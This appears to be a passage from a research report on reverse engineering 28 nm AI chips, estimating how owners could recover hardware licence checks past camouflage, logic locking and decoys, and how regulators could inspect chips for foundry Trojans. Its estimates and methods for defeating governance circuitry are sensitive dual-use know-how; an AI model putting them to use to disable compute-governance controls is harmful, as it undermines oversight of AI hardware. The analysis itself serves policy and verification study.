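An analyst can do this with many unknown gates at once. A program called a SAT solver looks for an input on which two of the remaining candidate circuits would give different outputs. The analyst applies this input to the working chip and rules out every candidate whose output differs from the chip's. One test can eliminate a large share of the candidates, so the search may finish after a few dozen or a few hundred tests instead of 2<sup>64</sup>. Zhou, Rezaei and Shen (2019) write that this attack broke all the traditional schemes for locking circuits (discussed below). Rahman and colleagues list it among the successful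 attacks on camouflage.

Designers responded with circuits in which each test eliminates very few candidates. This requires the candidates to behave almost identically, because a few random tests would distinguish two circuits that gave different outputs for half of all inputs. If the wrong candidates differ from the real circuit on only one input in 2<sup>64</sup>, an analyst who picks any of them has a nearly perfect description. That's enough to understand how a usage meter works, though it may be no use to somebody who wants to sell exact copies.

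The hard part of testing a licensing block would be access. The published attacks usually assume that the analyst can set and read the chip's internal storage elements through its test circuits, but a careful manufacturer would disable those circuits before shipping. The owner could then send inputs only as licences. Because the chip rejects any licence without a valid signature, the owner couldn't choose the inputs that reach the meter behind the signature check.

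However, the owner may not need many tests. In a hash engine, the owner can use the published standard to identify disguised gates, just as they can use it to find netlist errors. In a 50-bit counter with 45 bits visible, the other five are easy to guess. Camouflage is therefore most useful in the controller.

### Locks made of extra gates

Logic locking adds gates that make a circuit give wrong results unless it receives a secret key. The simplest lock puts an XOR gate in the middle of a wire and connects the gate's second input to a key bit. The signal passes unchanged if the bit is 0 and is inverted if the bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the opposite. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) gives the example of a small selector circuit that has one gate of each kind and works only with the key 01.

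Locking was meant to protect the design from the foundry. The designer sends the foundry a locked layout, gets back chips that don't work, and writes the key into their memory at a trusted site. The owner of an AI chip is in a much better position to attack the lock than the foundry, because the chip arrives unlocked, with the key inside. Rahman and colleagues call the end user the most overlooked threat in the field, and they regard a locking scheme as broken once somebody exposes the key. The correct key normally depends on the circuit, which is the same on every chip, so reading the key from one chip reveals it for all of them. This is also why they consider PUFs unsuitable for locking keys.

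Attackers have broken many locks without reading the key. In the simple scheme above, the type of gate reveals the key bit, because each XOR needs a 0 and each XNOR needs a 1. Designers rely on optimisation software to obscure this pattern, but the software follows fixed rules. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) used those rules to show that locking was weaker than researchers had assumed, even against an attacker with no working chip. It also proposed a replacement, Meerkat, with a formal proof of security and moderate overheads.

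Tan, Karri and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security*, had teams of designers produce locked circuits for teams of attackers, and reported several shortcomings in existing techniques and how researchers evaluated them. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), who are designers themselves, agree in *Revisiting Logic Encryption* that most locking schemes have been challenged over time. One of the more advanced schemes replaces XOR gates with switches that choose between a true wire and a false one, so that the gate type reveals nothing. A program called MuxLink guessed the scheme's key bits with up to 100% accuracy by predicting which wires belonged together. The scheme also slowed Karn and colleagues' test circuits by 472% on average.

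They respond by encrypting the circuit itself. They first rewrite it using only NAND and NOR gates, write 0 for each NAND and 1 for each NOR, and encrypt the resulting string of bits with the AES cipher. Turning the encrypted bits back into gates gives a scrambled circuit. For example, NAND, NAND, NOR becomes 001, and if the cipher turns this into 101, the new circuit has NOR, NAND, NOR. A second circuit corrects the scrambled circuit's outputs if it receives the right key.

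Karn and colleagues then tried to identify the protected circuits with GNN-RE, a neural network that recognises what a piece of a netlist does. It scored 72% on the unprotected circuits. Two conventional locks reduced this only to 60% and 57%, so the network could often recognise a circuit that was still locked. The score fell to 29% with a scheme that hides gates in small look-up tables, and to 26% with the new method.

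These results come from test circuits of 182 to 10,696 gates, a reasonable size for a licence controller. But the attackers in the tests had only the netlist, and Karn and colleagues leave attacks with a working chip to future work. The equations in their paper imply that a wrong key bit only inverts an output. If so, an owner who could observe the block's outputs on a working chip might need just one test to find which outputs to invert back.

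### Hiding the function in memory

A more drastic solution from the theory of logic locking is to use a universal circuit, which can perform any function up to a certain size, depending on the data loaded into it. A photograph of the circuit reveals nothing about the function except its maximum size. *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking* (2022) argues that earlier definitions of security were wrong or incomplete, and proves that universal circuits satisfy its own definition. It also shows that anything more efficient has to rely on cryptographic assumptions.

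A practical chip could come close to this with a small programmable region, like those in an FPGA. In *On the Difficulty of FSM-based Hardware Obfuscation*, Fyrbiak, Wallat and colleagues (2018) propose a version that changes part of the circuit while it runs, and say that it generally defeats existing reverse engineering algorithms. Earlier schemes tried to protect state machines by adding states that only the right sequence of inputs could get past.

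Programmable logic takes up many times more area than fixed gates. That may be acceptable for a controller with a few hundred gates. *A Critical Evaluation of the Paradigm Shift* (2019) argues that lock designers have been too reluctant to use more area, and reports that a simple scheme can be provably secure if they accept a higher overhead. But a programmable region's function is stored as data, so instead of recognising gates, the owner has to read a memory or, as with the iPhone's vibration controller, a configuration file.

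### Decoys and dispersal

Decoy logic looks useful but has no effect on what the chip does. A designer could include three usage meters, only one of which can stop the clock, or connect the real meter to hundreds of unrelated gates through dummy inputs. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* explains that dummy wires with a fixed value use no extra switching power, but those that switch have to drive more wiring, and large numbers of them crowd the layout and slow the circuit down.

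Decoys probably give weak protection on their own. An analyst can trace backwards from the arithmetic units' clock and rule out any meter with no path to that clock. If dummy inputs create false paths, simulation can help, but only if the analyst knows which inputs are dummies. Decoys therefore need camouflage to be convincing.

Dispersal means scattering the cells of the licence check across the die instead of keeping them together. This makes the wires longer and slower, which a licence check can tolerate. The main effect is that the analyst needs fine images of the whole die instead of one small block. At the rate assumed earlier, imaging a 100 mm² die would take 93 days, compared with less than five for a 5 mm² block. The larger netlist would also contain many more wrong connections to correct.

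Once the analyst has the full netlist, the position of the cells matters much less, because the connections between them are the same wherever they sit. Merging the licence check with other logic would confuse the analyst more than moving it would. Petrie suggests something similar, but to make tampering harder even for an owner who understands the whole circuit. He wants the chip to compare several meters with each other and to tie the licence check to operations that happen often and are difficult to disable.

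### One delay or a cost for every chip

A mature-node foundry should be able to make most of these protections. Locking, decoys and dispersal use ordinary cells and wires, so they are mainly a job for the design team. Fuses are routine, and Rahman and colleagues show one from a 20 nm Qualcomm modem made by TSMC. Foundries normally offer transistors with several threshold voltages at 28 nm, which helps with some kinds of camouflage. It is less certain that a foundry could make dummy contacts and always-on transistors, because they need special cells that it has to approve and test. Knechtel and Patnaik (2019) say only that some of the many proposed schemes had been implemented in silicon. The foundry would also know how the disguise worked, since it needs the layout to make the chip.

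| Protection | What the foundry has to provide | What it costs the reverse engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Locking with a shared key | Ordinary cells and a memory for the key | One delay per design |
| Decoys and dispersal | Ordinary cells and wires | One delay per design |
| Camouflaged cells | Special cells or doping | One delay per design, less if the cells are reused |
| Encrypted firmware | A memory for the key | One delay per decryption key, then a little reading per update |
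| A private key unique to each chip | Fuses, another writable memory or a PUF | One extraction for every chip |

All the disguises are in the first group, because a solution for one chip works for every copy. If an owner of 10,000 chips needs six extra months to work out the camouflage, that adds less than half an hour per chip. An extraction that takes one day but must be repeated on every chip would take 27 years for the same 10,000, unless several teams work in parallel.

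The delay also tends to shrink as analysts gain experience. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* describes how analysts apply what they learned from one disguise to the next, so designers must keep inventing new ones. A manufacturer that used the same camouflaged cells in three generations of chips would get the full delay only from the first.

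## Time, money and people needed by a firm or a state

At least two firms sell the work described so far, so a chip's owner can pay one of them instead of building a laboratory. Whether this makes the work routine at 28 nm and above depends on how much of the chip the owner needs reverse engineered and who is free to do it.

### What commercial laboratories offer

According to *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering*, a page describing TechInsights' services, a high-level teardown can take weeks, but extracting a full circuit or analysing a chip transistor by transistor can take several months. On its *Reverse Engineering Subscriptions* page, the company claims to extract circuits from chips down to 3 nm, several generations more advanced than 28 nm.

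These are a vendor's claims, and neither page gives a chip size, a price, a team size or an error rate. Many of the firm's clients are in patent disputes and have to show that a particular circuit matches a patent claim. So "full circuit extraction" may often mean extracting a whole block rather than a whole chip.

Older accounts make the claims more believable. In *Reverse Engineering in the Semiconductor Industry* (2007), Torrance and James wrote that Chipworks was extracting circuits from 65 nm chips. By 2009 they were describing the same work at 45 nm. Chipworks later merged with TechInsights, which has probably been working on 28 nm chips since they came out.

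Karadağ and colleagues write that hardware reverse engineering needs skilled professionals and preparation and imaging equipment costing several million dollars, so it is used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain checks. It lacks the large hobbyist community that trains newcomers and builds tools for software reverse engineering. Hepp and colleagues interviewed only 21 experts for their scoring system, five of whom had developed it, and attribute the small number partly to the limited pool of specialists.

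*Finding the AES Bits in the Haystack* reports that it is difficult to get a die completely flat with low- to medium-priced tools. This lowers the quality of the images, so the software recognises less and people have to review its output for millions of gates.

Both accounts can be true if the work is routine for a handful of organisations and out of reach for nearly everyone else. This would hardly reassure a regulator, because the owner needs only one capable supplier. But if suppliers are that scarce, the wait for one could matter as much as the methods it uses.

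The interviews also give a rough idea of which results experts find hardest to get. Hepp and colleagues asked the experts how severe an attack would be if it depended on a given result, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that needs only a photograph of the die scored 0.90. The score fell to 0.34 for one that needs a netlist and 0.07 for one that needs a complete understanding of the circuit, presumably because few attackers would get that far. These scores are opinions about severity and can't be converted into weeks of work.

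### From "several months" to "a few days"

The most specific public claim about speed comes from the French firm Texplained. *On the Impact of Automating the IC Analysis Process* (Thomas and Nedospasov, 2015) reported that the company's ARES software cut the time for one study from several months to a few days. The target was a secure microcontroller, the kind of small protected processor found in smart cards. According to the paper, it had remained undefeated in the field for over ten years.

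Their own breakdown is longer than a few days:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Removing the layers, imaging them and checking the extracted features | About two weeks |
| Identifying 22,000 gates | Within one week |
| Tracing the flash memory's outputs to the processor's instruction registers | About one day |
| Checking that the logic behind those registers fitted the suspected processor type | Several days |
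| Tracing the other two kinds of memory | About two days |
| Understanding the encryption circuits | Up to a month (estimated, not done) |

The completed tasks add up to a little over four weeks, so "a few days" can only refer to the tracing. The "several months" is an estimate for doing the work by hand, since nobody repeated the study without the software. Thomas and Nedospasov also leave out the time spent writing ARES, which drew on about ten years of building such tools. Texplained uses the software professionally, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison.

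Two features of the chip made the analysis easier. The analysts didn't know the processor type at the start, but the chip's standard cells also appeared in general-purpose microcontrollers, which narrowed down the options. The flash memory's 16 output circuits were clearly visible along its edge, so the analysts knew where to start tracing. They also only wanted to find wires from which an attacker could read the memories, so they didn't have to understand most of the chip.

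A licence check in an AI chip would be harder in all these respects. The chip has millions of gates, and the owner has to understand what the control logic does as well as where a signal runs. The study's estimate of two weeks for preparation, imaging and checking is still useful, and these steps took longer than any of the tracing. The study also shows that good software can follow a single path through a circuit in a day once the images are reliable.

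### An estimate for three cases

The total time can be broken down like this:

time = preparation + (imaging time ÷ number of microscopes) + netlist extraction + analysis

In each case below, the owner wants to understand a hardwired licence check of about 30,000 gates, as in the earlier invented example. The gates are not disguised, the laboratory already has its equipment and staff, and the figures are in weeks. Values marked "sourced" are published figures or follow from them, and values marked "assumed" are judgements.

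| Stage | 1 mm² block in a known place | Block that must first be found | Whole 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–8 (assumed) | 2–12 (assumed) | 4–26 (assumed) |
| Finding the block | – | 1–12 (assumed) | – |
| Imaging | 0.1 (assumed) to 1.3 (sourced) | 0.7 (assumed) to 7 (sourced) | 11 (assumed) to 106 (sourced) |
| Netlist extraction | 1 (sourced) to 5 (partly sourced) | 3–16 (assumed) | 8–74 (partly sourced) |
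| Analysis | 2–26 (assumed) | 4–39 (assumed) | 8–52 (assumed) |
| **Total** | **4–40 weeks** | **11–86 weeks** | **31–258 weeks** |

**Preparation.** No public source gives the total preparation time for a 28 nm die. The low value for a known block is one week, half of what Thomas and Nedospasov allow for preparation, imaging and checking together. The high values include time to learn an unfamiliar process and replace spoiled dies. The whole die takes longest because the laboratory has to keep a surface 28 mm across flat at every layer.

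Finding the block takes one week if the first guess is right and three months if the team has to follow several false leads. This estimate assumes that a coarse photograph of one layer, like the one Courbon took overnight, narrows the search to 5 mm².

**Imaging.** The times come from the earlier formula, with 20 image sets and 5 nm pixels. The low values assume 10 million pixels a second, and the high values assume 1 million, the fastest setting in Asadi's slides. The block cases assume one microscope, and the whole-die case assumes ten.

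A multi-beam microscope could replace several of the ten microscopes. *Morphomics via Next-generation Electron Microscopy* (2021), a review of imaging in biology, describes an instrument that scans with 61 beams at once. One group used such a microscope to image 5.7 mm² of human bone tissue in about 75 billion pixels, or roughly 9 nm per pixel. That is close to the resolution needed for a 28 nm chip, and the area is slightly larger than the 5 mm² search region. However, bone is a different material, and a chip would need about 20 such passes. If 60 beams could each record 10 million pixels a second, the low estimate of the total time for the whole die would fall from 31 weeks to about 22.

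**Netlist extraction.** Thomas and Nedospasov identified 22,000 gates in a week, so one week is a reasonable low estimate for 30,000 gates if the laboratory already has the cell library. The high estimate is about five weeks for five people. The 30,000 gates have about 120,000 connections, of which some 6,600 would be wrong at SAMSEM's error rate for unfamiliar chips. The high estimate assumes that correcting these errors takes a minute each, or 110 hours in total, that finding them takes four times as long as correcting them, and that labelling 500 unfamiliar cell layouts takes another 500 hours.

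The search region is harder to estimate. At 28 nm, a square millimetre of pure logic holds very roughly a million cells, so 5 mm² could hold five million. The analyst would start at the signature arithmetic and check only the wires that lead to and from it, rather than correct every connection in the region.

The whole die might have 400 million cells if half of its area is memory. At SAMSEM's two error rates, between 10 million and 88 million of its connections would be wrong. A processor with eight identical cores has eight copies of most circuits, which software could compare to repair errors. If it repaired 90% of them, 50 people could correct the rest in 8 to 74 weeks, at a minute per error. If it repaired only half, they would need five times as long.

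The values for analysis rely mainly on the iPhone project, in which Klix and colleagues needed months for their first circuit and a few days for a much smaller second one. The licence check has more gates than either, but much of it implements published standards. In the second and third cases, the analyst also has to tell the licence check apart from other circuits that verify signatures, such as the one that authenticates firmware.

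Analysis takes the most time in both block cases. A second microscope would save at most five days on the known block, while a second analyst who had worked on a similar circuit might save months. For the whole die, imaging takes the most time, and going from ten microscopes to twenty would save between five weeks and a year.

The totals assume that each stage starts when the previous one ends. Software can process one layer while the microscope photographs the next, so a well-organised team would finish somewhat sooner. Most projects should fall well inside the range, because the low totals assume that every stage goes well and the high totals assume that every stage goes badly.

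### What it would cost

Staff costs follow from the same estimate. If a skilled employee costs $200,000 a year including overheads, and the team is five people for a block and 50 for the whole die, the figures are:

| | Known block | Block to be found | Whole die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $80,000–$770,000 | $210,000–$1.7 million | $6 million–$50 million |
| Computing for segmentation | 780 GPU hours | 3,900 GPU hours | 624,000 GPU hours |
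| Computing cost at $3 an hour | $2,300 | $12,000 | $1.9 million |

The computing hours are calculated from SAMSEM's speed on an H100, while the salary, team sizes and hourly price are assumptions. The staff figures for the whole die are probably too high, because 50 people would not be busy throughout. A laboratory would charge its client more than its own costs, and a newcomer would also need to pay for the multi-million-dollar equipment that Karadağ and colleagues mention. Ten microscopes at an assumed $1 million each would add $10 million.

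Money is unlikely to stop a company that has bought thousands of AI processors from having a block analysed, or a state from having the whole die analysed. Hiring is harder, since either could order ten microscopes but may not find 50 people who know how to use the results. In 2007, Torrance and James wrote that organising a recovered circuit so that others can understand it takes very experienced analysts.

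### Laboratory, chipmaker and state

The following comparison is largely inference, because none of these organisations publishes its capacity.

| | Commercial laboratory | Chipmaker | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Chosen for this work | Factory tools for checking its own chips | Can buy its own or use a contractor's |
| Staff | Experienced, but busy with other clients | Many designers, fewer reverse engineers | Can hire from both, or train people over several years |
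| Samples | What the client supplies | What it can buy | Can also seize chips |
| Foundry documents | Usually only its own measurements | Sometimes, under a confidentiality agreement | Through a domestic foundry or espionage |
| Parallel work | Limited by other orders | Limited by its factory's needs | Can assign several teams |

A commercial laboratory could probably start soonest. It has delayering recipes, trained software and cell libraries from earlier 28 nm chips, which should put it near the low end of the estimates for preparation and netlist extraction. It is less likely to have experts in cryptography and licensing, though a client could supply them.

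A chipmaker already has some of the equipment. Torrance and James note that every chip factory has a range of instruments for process control and failure analysis, and that Chipworks used laboratory-scale versions of these. A company that designs its own chips for the same 28 nm process may also have the foundry's cell layouts and the thickness of each layer. In the high case for a known block, the cell layouts would save the 500 hours of labelling, nearly half the work of extracting the netlist. But using them to reverse engineer another customer's chip would probably breach the company's agreement with the foundry.

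The state's main advantage is that it can work on several tasks at once. One team can prepare dies while another trains on published designs, and two teams can extract the same block independently and compare their netlists, as Chipworks did with the encrypted chip. The state can also keep going after a failure that would use up a private client's budget.

Karadağ and colleagues point out that a government agency can't independently verify a contractor's results when the tools and data are proprietary. This matters less for a licence check, because the agency can give the same genuine licence to the recovered circuit and a working chip and see whether they behave the same.

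Public research reveals little about what states can do. In the survey, 10% of publications with defence funding or affiliations released software, images or other material, compared with 19% of those without defence or industry links. States that keep their work secret could be highly skilled or could be facing ordinary difficulties.

Some useful attacks don't need the resources of a state. Hepp and colleagues assess one in which the attacker photographs one chip to find the storage cells of an AES circuit, then aims a laser at the same places on a second chip. Knowing the positions and some details of the circuit and its timing shortened the attack by a factor of several hundred. They class the attack as work for a specialised laboratory, one level below attacks that require the unlimited resources of a state.

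### The second chip

Manufacturers often release a corrected version of a chip, called a revision, or a successor made on the same process. An owner who analysed the first version still has the delayering recipe, the cell library, the software trained on images of that chip and a description of the licence check.

The saving depends on what the manufacturer changed. Manufacturers often make small corrections by changing only the wiring, so that they have to replace only some of the masks, the patterned plates that define the layers. The transistor layer then stays the same, and the owner can look for differences in a few metal layers. If the design software has rearranged the cells, the owner needs a new netlist, but a program can match it against the old one so that the owner can concentrate on the parts that don't match.

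For a known block on the same process, a revision might take 1 to 3 weeks of preparation, up to 9 days of imaging, 1 to 2 weeks of netlist extraction and a few days to 4 weeks of analysis. The total is about 3 to 10 weeks, compared with 4 to 40 weeks for the first chip. All of these values are assumptions except the imaging time at the slower rate, but the few days Klix and colleagues spent on their second circuit suggest the shorter analysis time is realistic.

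For chips made on the 12 nm FinFET process that Skymizer plans to use next, the laboratory would need new recipes, a new cell library and probably some retraining of its software. Its understanding of how the licence check works would still apply, unless the manufacturer redesigned the check too.

### What the law allows

Taking a chip apart is generally legal in the United States. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives a designer exclusive rights over a chip's layout but makes an exception for copying the layout "for the purpose of teaching, analyzing, or evaluating the concepts or techniques" in it. Torrance and James quote this exception in both their papers and mention similar laws in Japan and the European Union. Their employer's business depended on a favourable reading of the law, but the wording clearly covers analysis.

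The exception leaves other legal limits in place. Selling a copy of the layout would still infringe the designer's rights, and patents apply separately. Copyright protects firmware, and US law restricts breaking the encryption that controls access to copyrighted works, with some exemptions for research. A purchase contract could also forbid the buyer to open the chip. If a government required licensing circuits, it could make tampering with them an offence, so an owner might be allowed to study the circuit but not to disable it.

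Export controls limit who can get the tools. Base's *ECCN 3D907* reproduces an entry in the US control list for software that aligns layers in electron microscope images, extracts layout data from them and generates a netlist. These are the main steps of netlist recovery. The stated reasons for the control include national security and regional stability. Another entry on Base covers electron microscopes designed for imaging chips, but only those that meet all of its conditions, such as positioning the sample to within 30 nm and storing images of more than 200 million pixels.

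Some other governments have adopted controls equivalent to those of the US, according to a US Commerce Department rule in the Federal Register (2024). Karadağ and colleagues warn that even open-source tools for reverse engineering chips could count as dual-use technology under EU rules, meaning technology with both civilian and military applications. A European laboratory might then need approval before sharing its software abroad.

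These limits affect a firm more than a state. A court can seize a firm's assets, a prosecutor can charge its employees, and it loses clients if it gets a reputation for breaking contracts. It also depends on its own government for export licences. A state can authorise its own laboratory, keep the project secret and ignore a foreign manufacturer's contract terms. Karadağ and colleagues similarly argue that legal restrictions often bind law-abiding researchers but not adversaries.

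Export controls could still slow a state that has no such tools. They would do less against a state that has its own chip factories, which already use electron microscopes, or that can write its own software or adapt published code.

### A range for the first chip

For an ordinary owner, who would have to find the block first, the best-fitting estimate is 11 to 86 weeks, or roughly three to twenty months. An established laboratory with experience of 28 nm chips would probably finish in the lower half of that range. TechInsights' figure of "several months" also falls there, but it is weak support because the company doesn't specify the size of the job. A state without a trained team would also need time to build one, which could easily take longer than the project itself.

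Preparing and imaging a small part of a 28 nm chip can fairly be called "routine" in a well-equipped laboratory, but recovering a whole large die cannot, since it could take anywhere from seven months to five years. Imaging accounts for the largest part of the gap between those estimates, about 40%, because the high estimate assumes a scanning speed ten times slower than the low one.

The main uncertainty for the block is how long people need to understand unfamiliar control logic. Analysis takes 39 of the 86 weeks in the high case, an estimate based on a handful of projects, none of which involved a licensing circuit in an AI chip. Disguised gates or encrypted firmware would make the analysis take longer.

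## Using the same methods to check that the circuitry is there

A regulator or buyer could use delayering and imaging to confirm that a foundry made the governance circuitry as designed. The foundry might, for example, leave out the licence check, or build it but leave its output wire disconnected. Security researchers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. An inspector who already has the chip's design can skip the slowest part of analysing a small block, which is working out what unfamiliar control logic does.

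Electrical tests are a weak defence against hardware Trojans. Ganji, Forte and colleagues (2019), in *The Power of IC Reverse Engineering for Hardware Trust and Assurance*, explain that the inputs that trigger a Trojan well hidden among billions of transistors are difficult to find, and that normal variation between chips can mask a small Trojan's effect on power use. They call reverse engineering the only foolproof way to detect tampering by a foundry. "Foolproof" is too strong, because some changes barely appear in the images.

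Some rules don't need this check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a state enforcing its own export controls can use a mechanism that other states don't trust. Rival states that rely on the same mechanism have more reason to inspect the chip's circuitry.

### Comparing instead of recovering

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the check into two comparisons. The inspector compares the manufactured chip with the claimed layout, then compares the layout with the claimed netlist. The first comparison is much easier than recovering an unknown chip:

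| Task | Unknown chip | Chip with a reference design |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the block | Search the die, for up to 12 weeks in the earlier estimate | Read its position from the layout file |
| Joining image tiles | Match the overlaps, which is ambiguous where patterns repeat | Place each tile where the layout fits |
| Identifying cells | Label perhaps 500 cell layouts | Check that each cell matches the one expected there |
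| Finding mistakes | Use rule checks, simulation or a second specimen | List the places where image and layout differ |
| Understanding the logic | Analyse the netlist, for 2 to 26 weeks for a known block | Review the design files once |

Comparing the images with the reference also makes imaging errors easier to catch. A speck of dust that seems to join two wires appears as a difference at a known position, which an engineer can inspect. Without a reference, the same speck can put a wrong connection in the netlist without anyone noticing. A speck would hide a real change only if it fell exactly on the altered spot and happened to make it match the reference.

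In the earlier high estimate for a 30,000-gate block, finding errors and labelling cells took 940 of the 1,050 hours of netlist extraction. With a reference, the only work left is examining about 6,600 differences, which takes 110 hours. Preparing and imaging a 1 mm² block then take most of the time, and the first chip might need one to ten weeks in total.

A perfect match shows only that the foundry followed the layout. If the inspector also distrusts the designer, somebody has to check that the design has no backdoor and that the rest of the chip uses the security block. Baker and colleagues warn that the block could be a decoy, and they list matching a scanned layout to the designers' original code as an open research problem. Running the design software again may not help, because it can produce a different layout each time, and a run for a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor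 cores.

A small, separate guard processor would be easier to check than a whole AI chip. Still, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts verifying such a processor among the main difficulties of the flexible guarantees that Petrie and colleagues proposed. It estimates, with low confidence, that the whole mechanism would take two to five years.

### Two published checks

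RESEC, a German project led by the chipmaker Infineon, aimed to build a complete reverse engineering process for chips at 40 nm and below, partly to detect malicious changes. In *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions*, Lippmann, Bette and colleagues demonstrated the unfinished process on a design that contained experimental Trojans. The project's closing summary, by Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues, reports advances in sample preparation, computer vision and netlist analysis, but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The project is good evidence that a major chipmaker considers the approach worth developing at these nodes, but a regulator can't tell from it how often the check would miss something.

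In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues describe Trojan Scanner, a check meant to take hours that leaves the metal layers in place. They thinned a smart-card die from the back until only 1 to 2 µm of silicon remained, then imaged the transistor regions through it with an electron microscope. Software aligned each image with a reference, removed noise and compared the two for brightness, contrast and structure. It marked areas with low similarity as suspicious.

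The die measured 1.5 by 1.5 mm, and the researchers don't state its process node. They had no original layout, so they used a high-quality scan as the reference. They also had no altered chips, so they edited the test images to add, remove or modify cells. The software found changes but also raised false alarms, mostly spots of a few pixels. Filtering out small spots removed many of these, but the example results still include false alarms and a missed change. The researchers don't report error rates.

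This was an easy test, because the reference and test images seem to show the same die. Two separately made chips would differ slightly in the shapes of their features and in the damage from polishing. A foundry may also move or resize cells to improve yield. Vashistha and colleagues assume that the foundry would tell the designer about these legitimate changes, which would otherwise look like tampering.

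The speed is still attractive. At one setting in their table, with pixels about 49 nm wide, scanning the die took 22.5 minutes. A 100 mm² die would take about 17 hours at that rate. A full set of images with 5 nm pixels would take 2.5 years at the same dwell time. It is unclear whether images with 49 nm pixels would reveal a changed gate at 28 nm.

The method's biggest gap for a licence check is that it doesn't examine the wiring. Vashistha and colleagues chose to image the transistor layer because most Trojans in their survey leave traces there. But a foundry could build every transistor of the usage meter correctly and connect the arithmetic units' enable wire permanently to the power supply. The transistor images would still match the reference, and the chip would always run without a licence. So the inspector also has to image the metal layers, at least along the path of that wire.

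HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* notes that there is no established formal process for ensuring that hardware is trustworthy across its supply chain. A regulator would have to decide for itself which layers to compare and how large a difference justifies rejecting a chip.

### How many chips to destroy

Inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors have to judge the chips that end up in use from a sample of others. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors visit factories and examine a sample of chips, potentially midway through production. The transistors may still be uncovered at that point, which would save much of the delayering, but inspectors would miss anything the foundry adds later.

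Suppose the foundry has altered a fraction *f* of the chips. A randomly chosen chip is unaltered with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is:

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of the chips are altered and the inspector examines 59, this is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 0.049. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. For small fractions, the number needed for 95% detection is roughly 3 ÷ *f*. The last column assumes that one microscope takes 22 hours to image a 1 mm² block on each chip, as in the faster of the earlier estimates:

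| Share altered | Chips for 95% detection | Chips for 99% detection | Imaging time for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 27 days |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 55 days |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 9 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 7.6 years |

The likely share of altered chips depends on how the foundry cheats. Masks print the same pattern on every chip, so changing a mask for the whole production run alters every chip, and one good inspection could find the change. To alter only 1% of chips, the foundry would need a second version of at least one mask and would have to track which wafers it printed with that version.

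Sampling works poorly against a small diversion from a large production run. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that random sampling tends to find violations quickly when compliant items don't vastly outnumber noncompliant ones. A state that wanted 1,000 unrestricted chips out of a million would need to alter only 0.1% of them. If inspectors destroyed one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

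Vashistha and colleagues overstate what a clean sample proves. In their example, a government orders 1,000 chips and finds no Trojan in 80 of them, and they conclude with 95% confidence that the other 920 are free of Trojans. But if only one of the 1,000 chips were altered, a sample of 80 would miss it 92% of the time. At 95% confidence, the clean sample supports only the conclusion that fewer than 36 of the 1,000 chips (3.6%) were altered.

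### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the inspector draws chips at random from all the chips made. Suppose a foundry makes 20 equal batches and alters every chip in one of them, so that *f* is 5%. An inspector who takes 59 chips from a single randomly chosen batch has a 5% chance of sampling an altered chip, instead of the 95% given by the formula. If the foundry chooses the samples, the chance may be zero. Chips from an undeclared production run never enter the sample.

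To speed up delayering, Baker and colleagues propose preparing a separate copy of the chip for each layer and scanning all the copies at once. This can cause a sampling problem, because if a change affects only the third metal layer, the inspector will see it only if the copy used for that layer is altered. Matching the protection of 59 complete inspections would then take 59 chips per layer, or 708 chips if there are twelve layers.

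The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every altered chip. If random dust or noise hides half the alterations, a sample of 59 has only a 78% chance of revealing at least one when 5% of chips are altered. Raising that chance to 95% takes 119 chips. If the imaging method can't show the change at all, a larger sample won't help.

False alarms also become more likely as the sample grows. If each genuine chip has a 2% chance of producing a false alarm that engineers can't explain, a sample of 59 genuine chips has a 70% chance of producing at least one. The inspector may be unable to recheck the suspicious layer, because it may already have been polished away. A second chip that looks normal wouldn't prove that the first was a false alarm, since the foundry might have altered only some of the chips. Keeping the images would help, as would taking spare chips from the same wafer,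 because chips from one wafer normally share the same masks.

### Changes that a clean sample can miss

Some alterations are too subtle to see in ordinary images. A foundry could use doping to hold a transistor permanently on or off, as in covert gates. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes such changes as detectable in theory but extremely difficult to find in practice, especially in large, advanced designs. It also reports that high-quality imaging of the contact layer, where wires meet transistors, costs 16 times as much as imaging a metal layer. Pixels a quarter as wide would account for that difference, because covering the same area would take 16 times as many.

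Designers use camouflaged cells to hinder reverse engineering, but these cells can also hinder inspection. Vashistha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish look-alike NAND and NOR cells that differ only in their contacts. The inspector can find the intended gate in the design files, but confirming that it is there would require finer images or removing layers.

Inspecting the silicon also doesn't show which licensing rules the firmware enforces. The firmware normally measures itself as the chip starts, so Baker and colleagues warn that a malicious version might conceal its own changes. They suggest also scanning the memory that holds the first program the chip runs. That works for read-only memory in the layout that all the chips share, but a destroyed sample's fuse settings don't show how the fuses are set in the chips in use.

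Someone could also replace or modify a chip after the inspector takes the samples. For example, a packaging company could put a different die inside an identical package. Tamper-evident seals and supervised transport could reduce this risk. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals on nuclear materials as a precedent.

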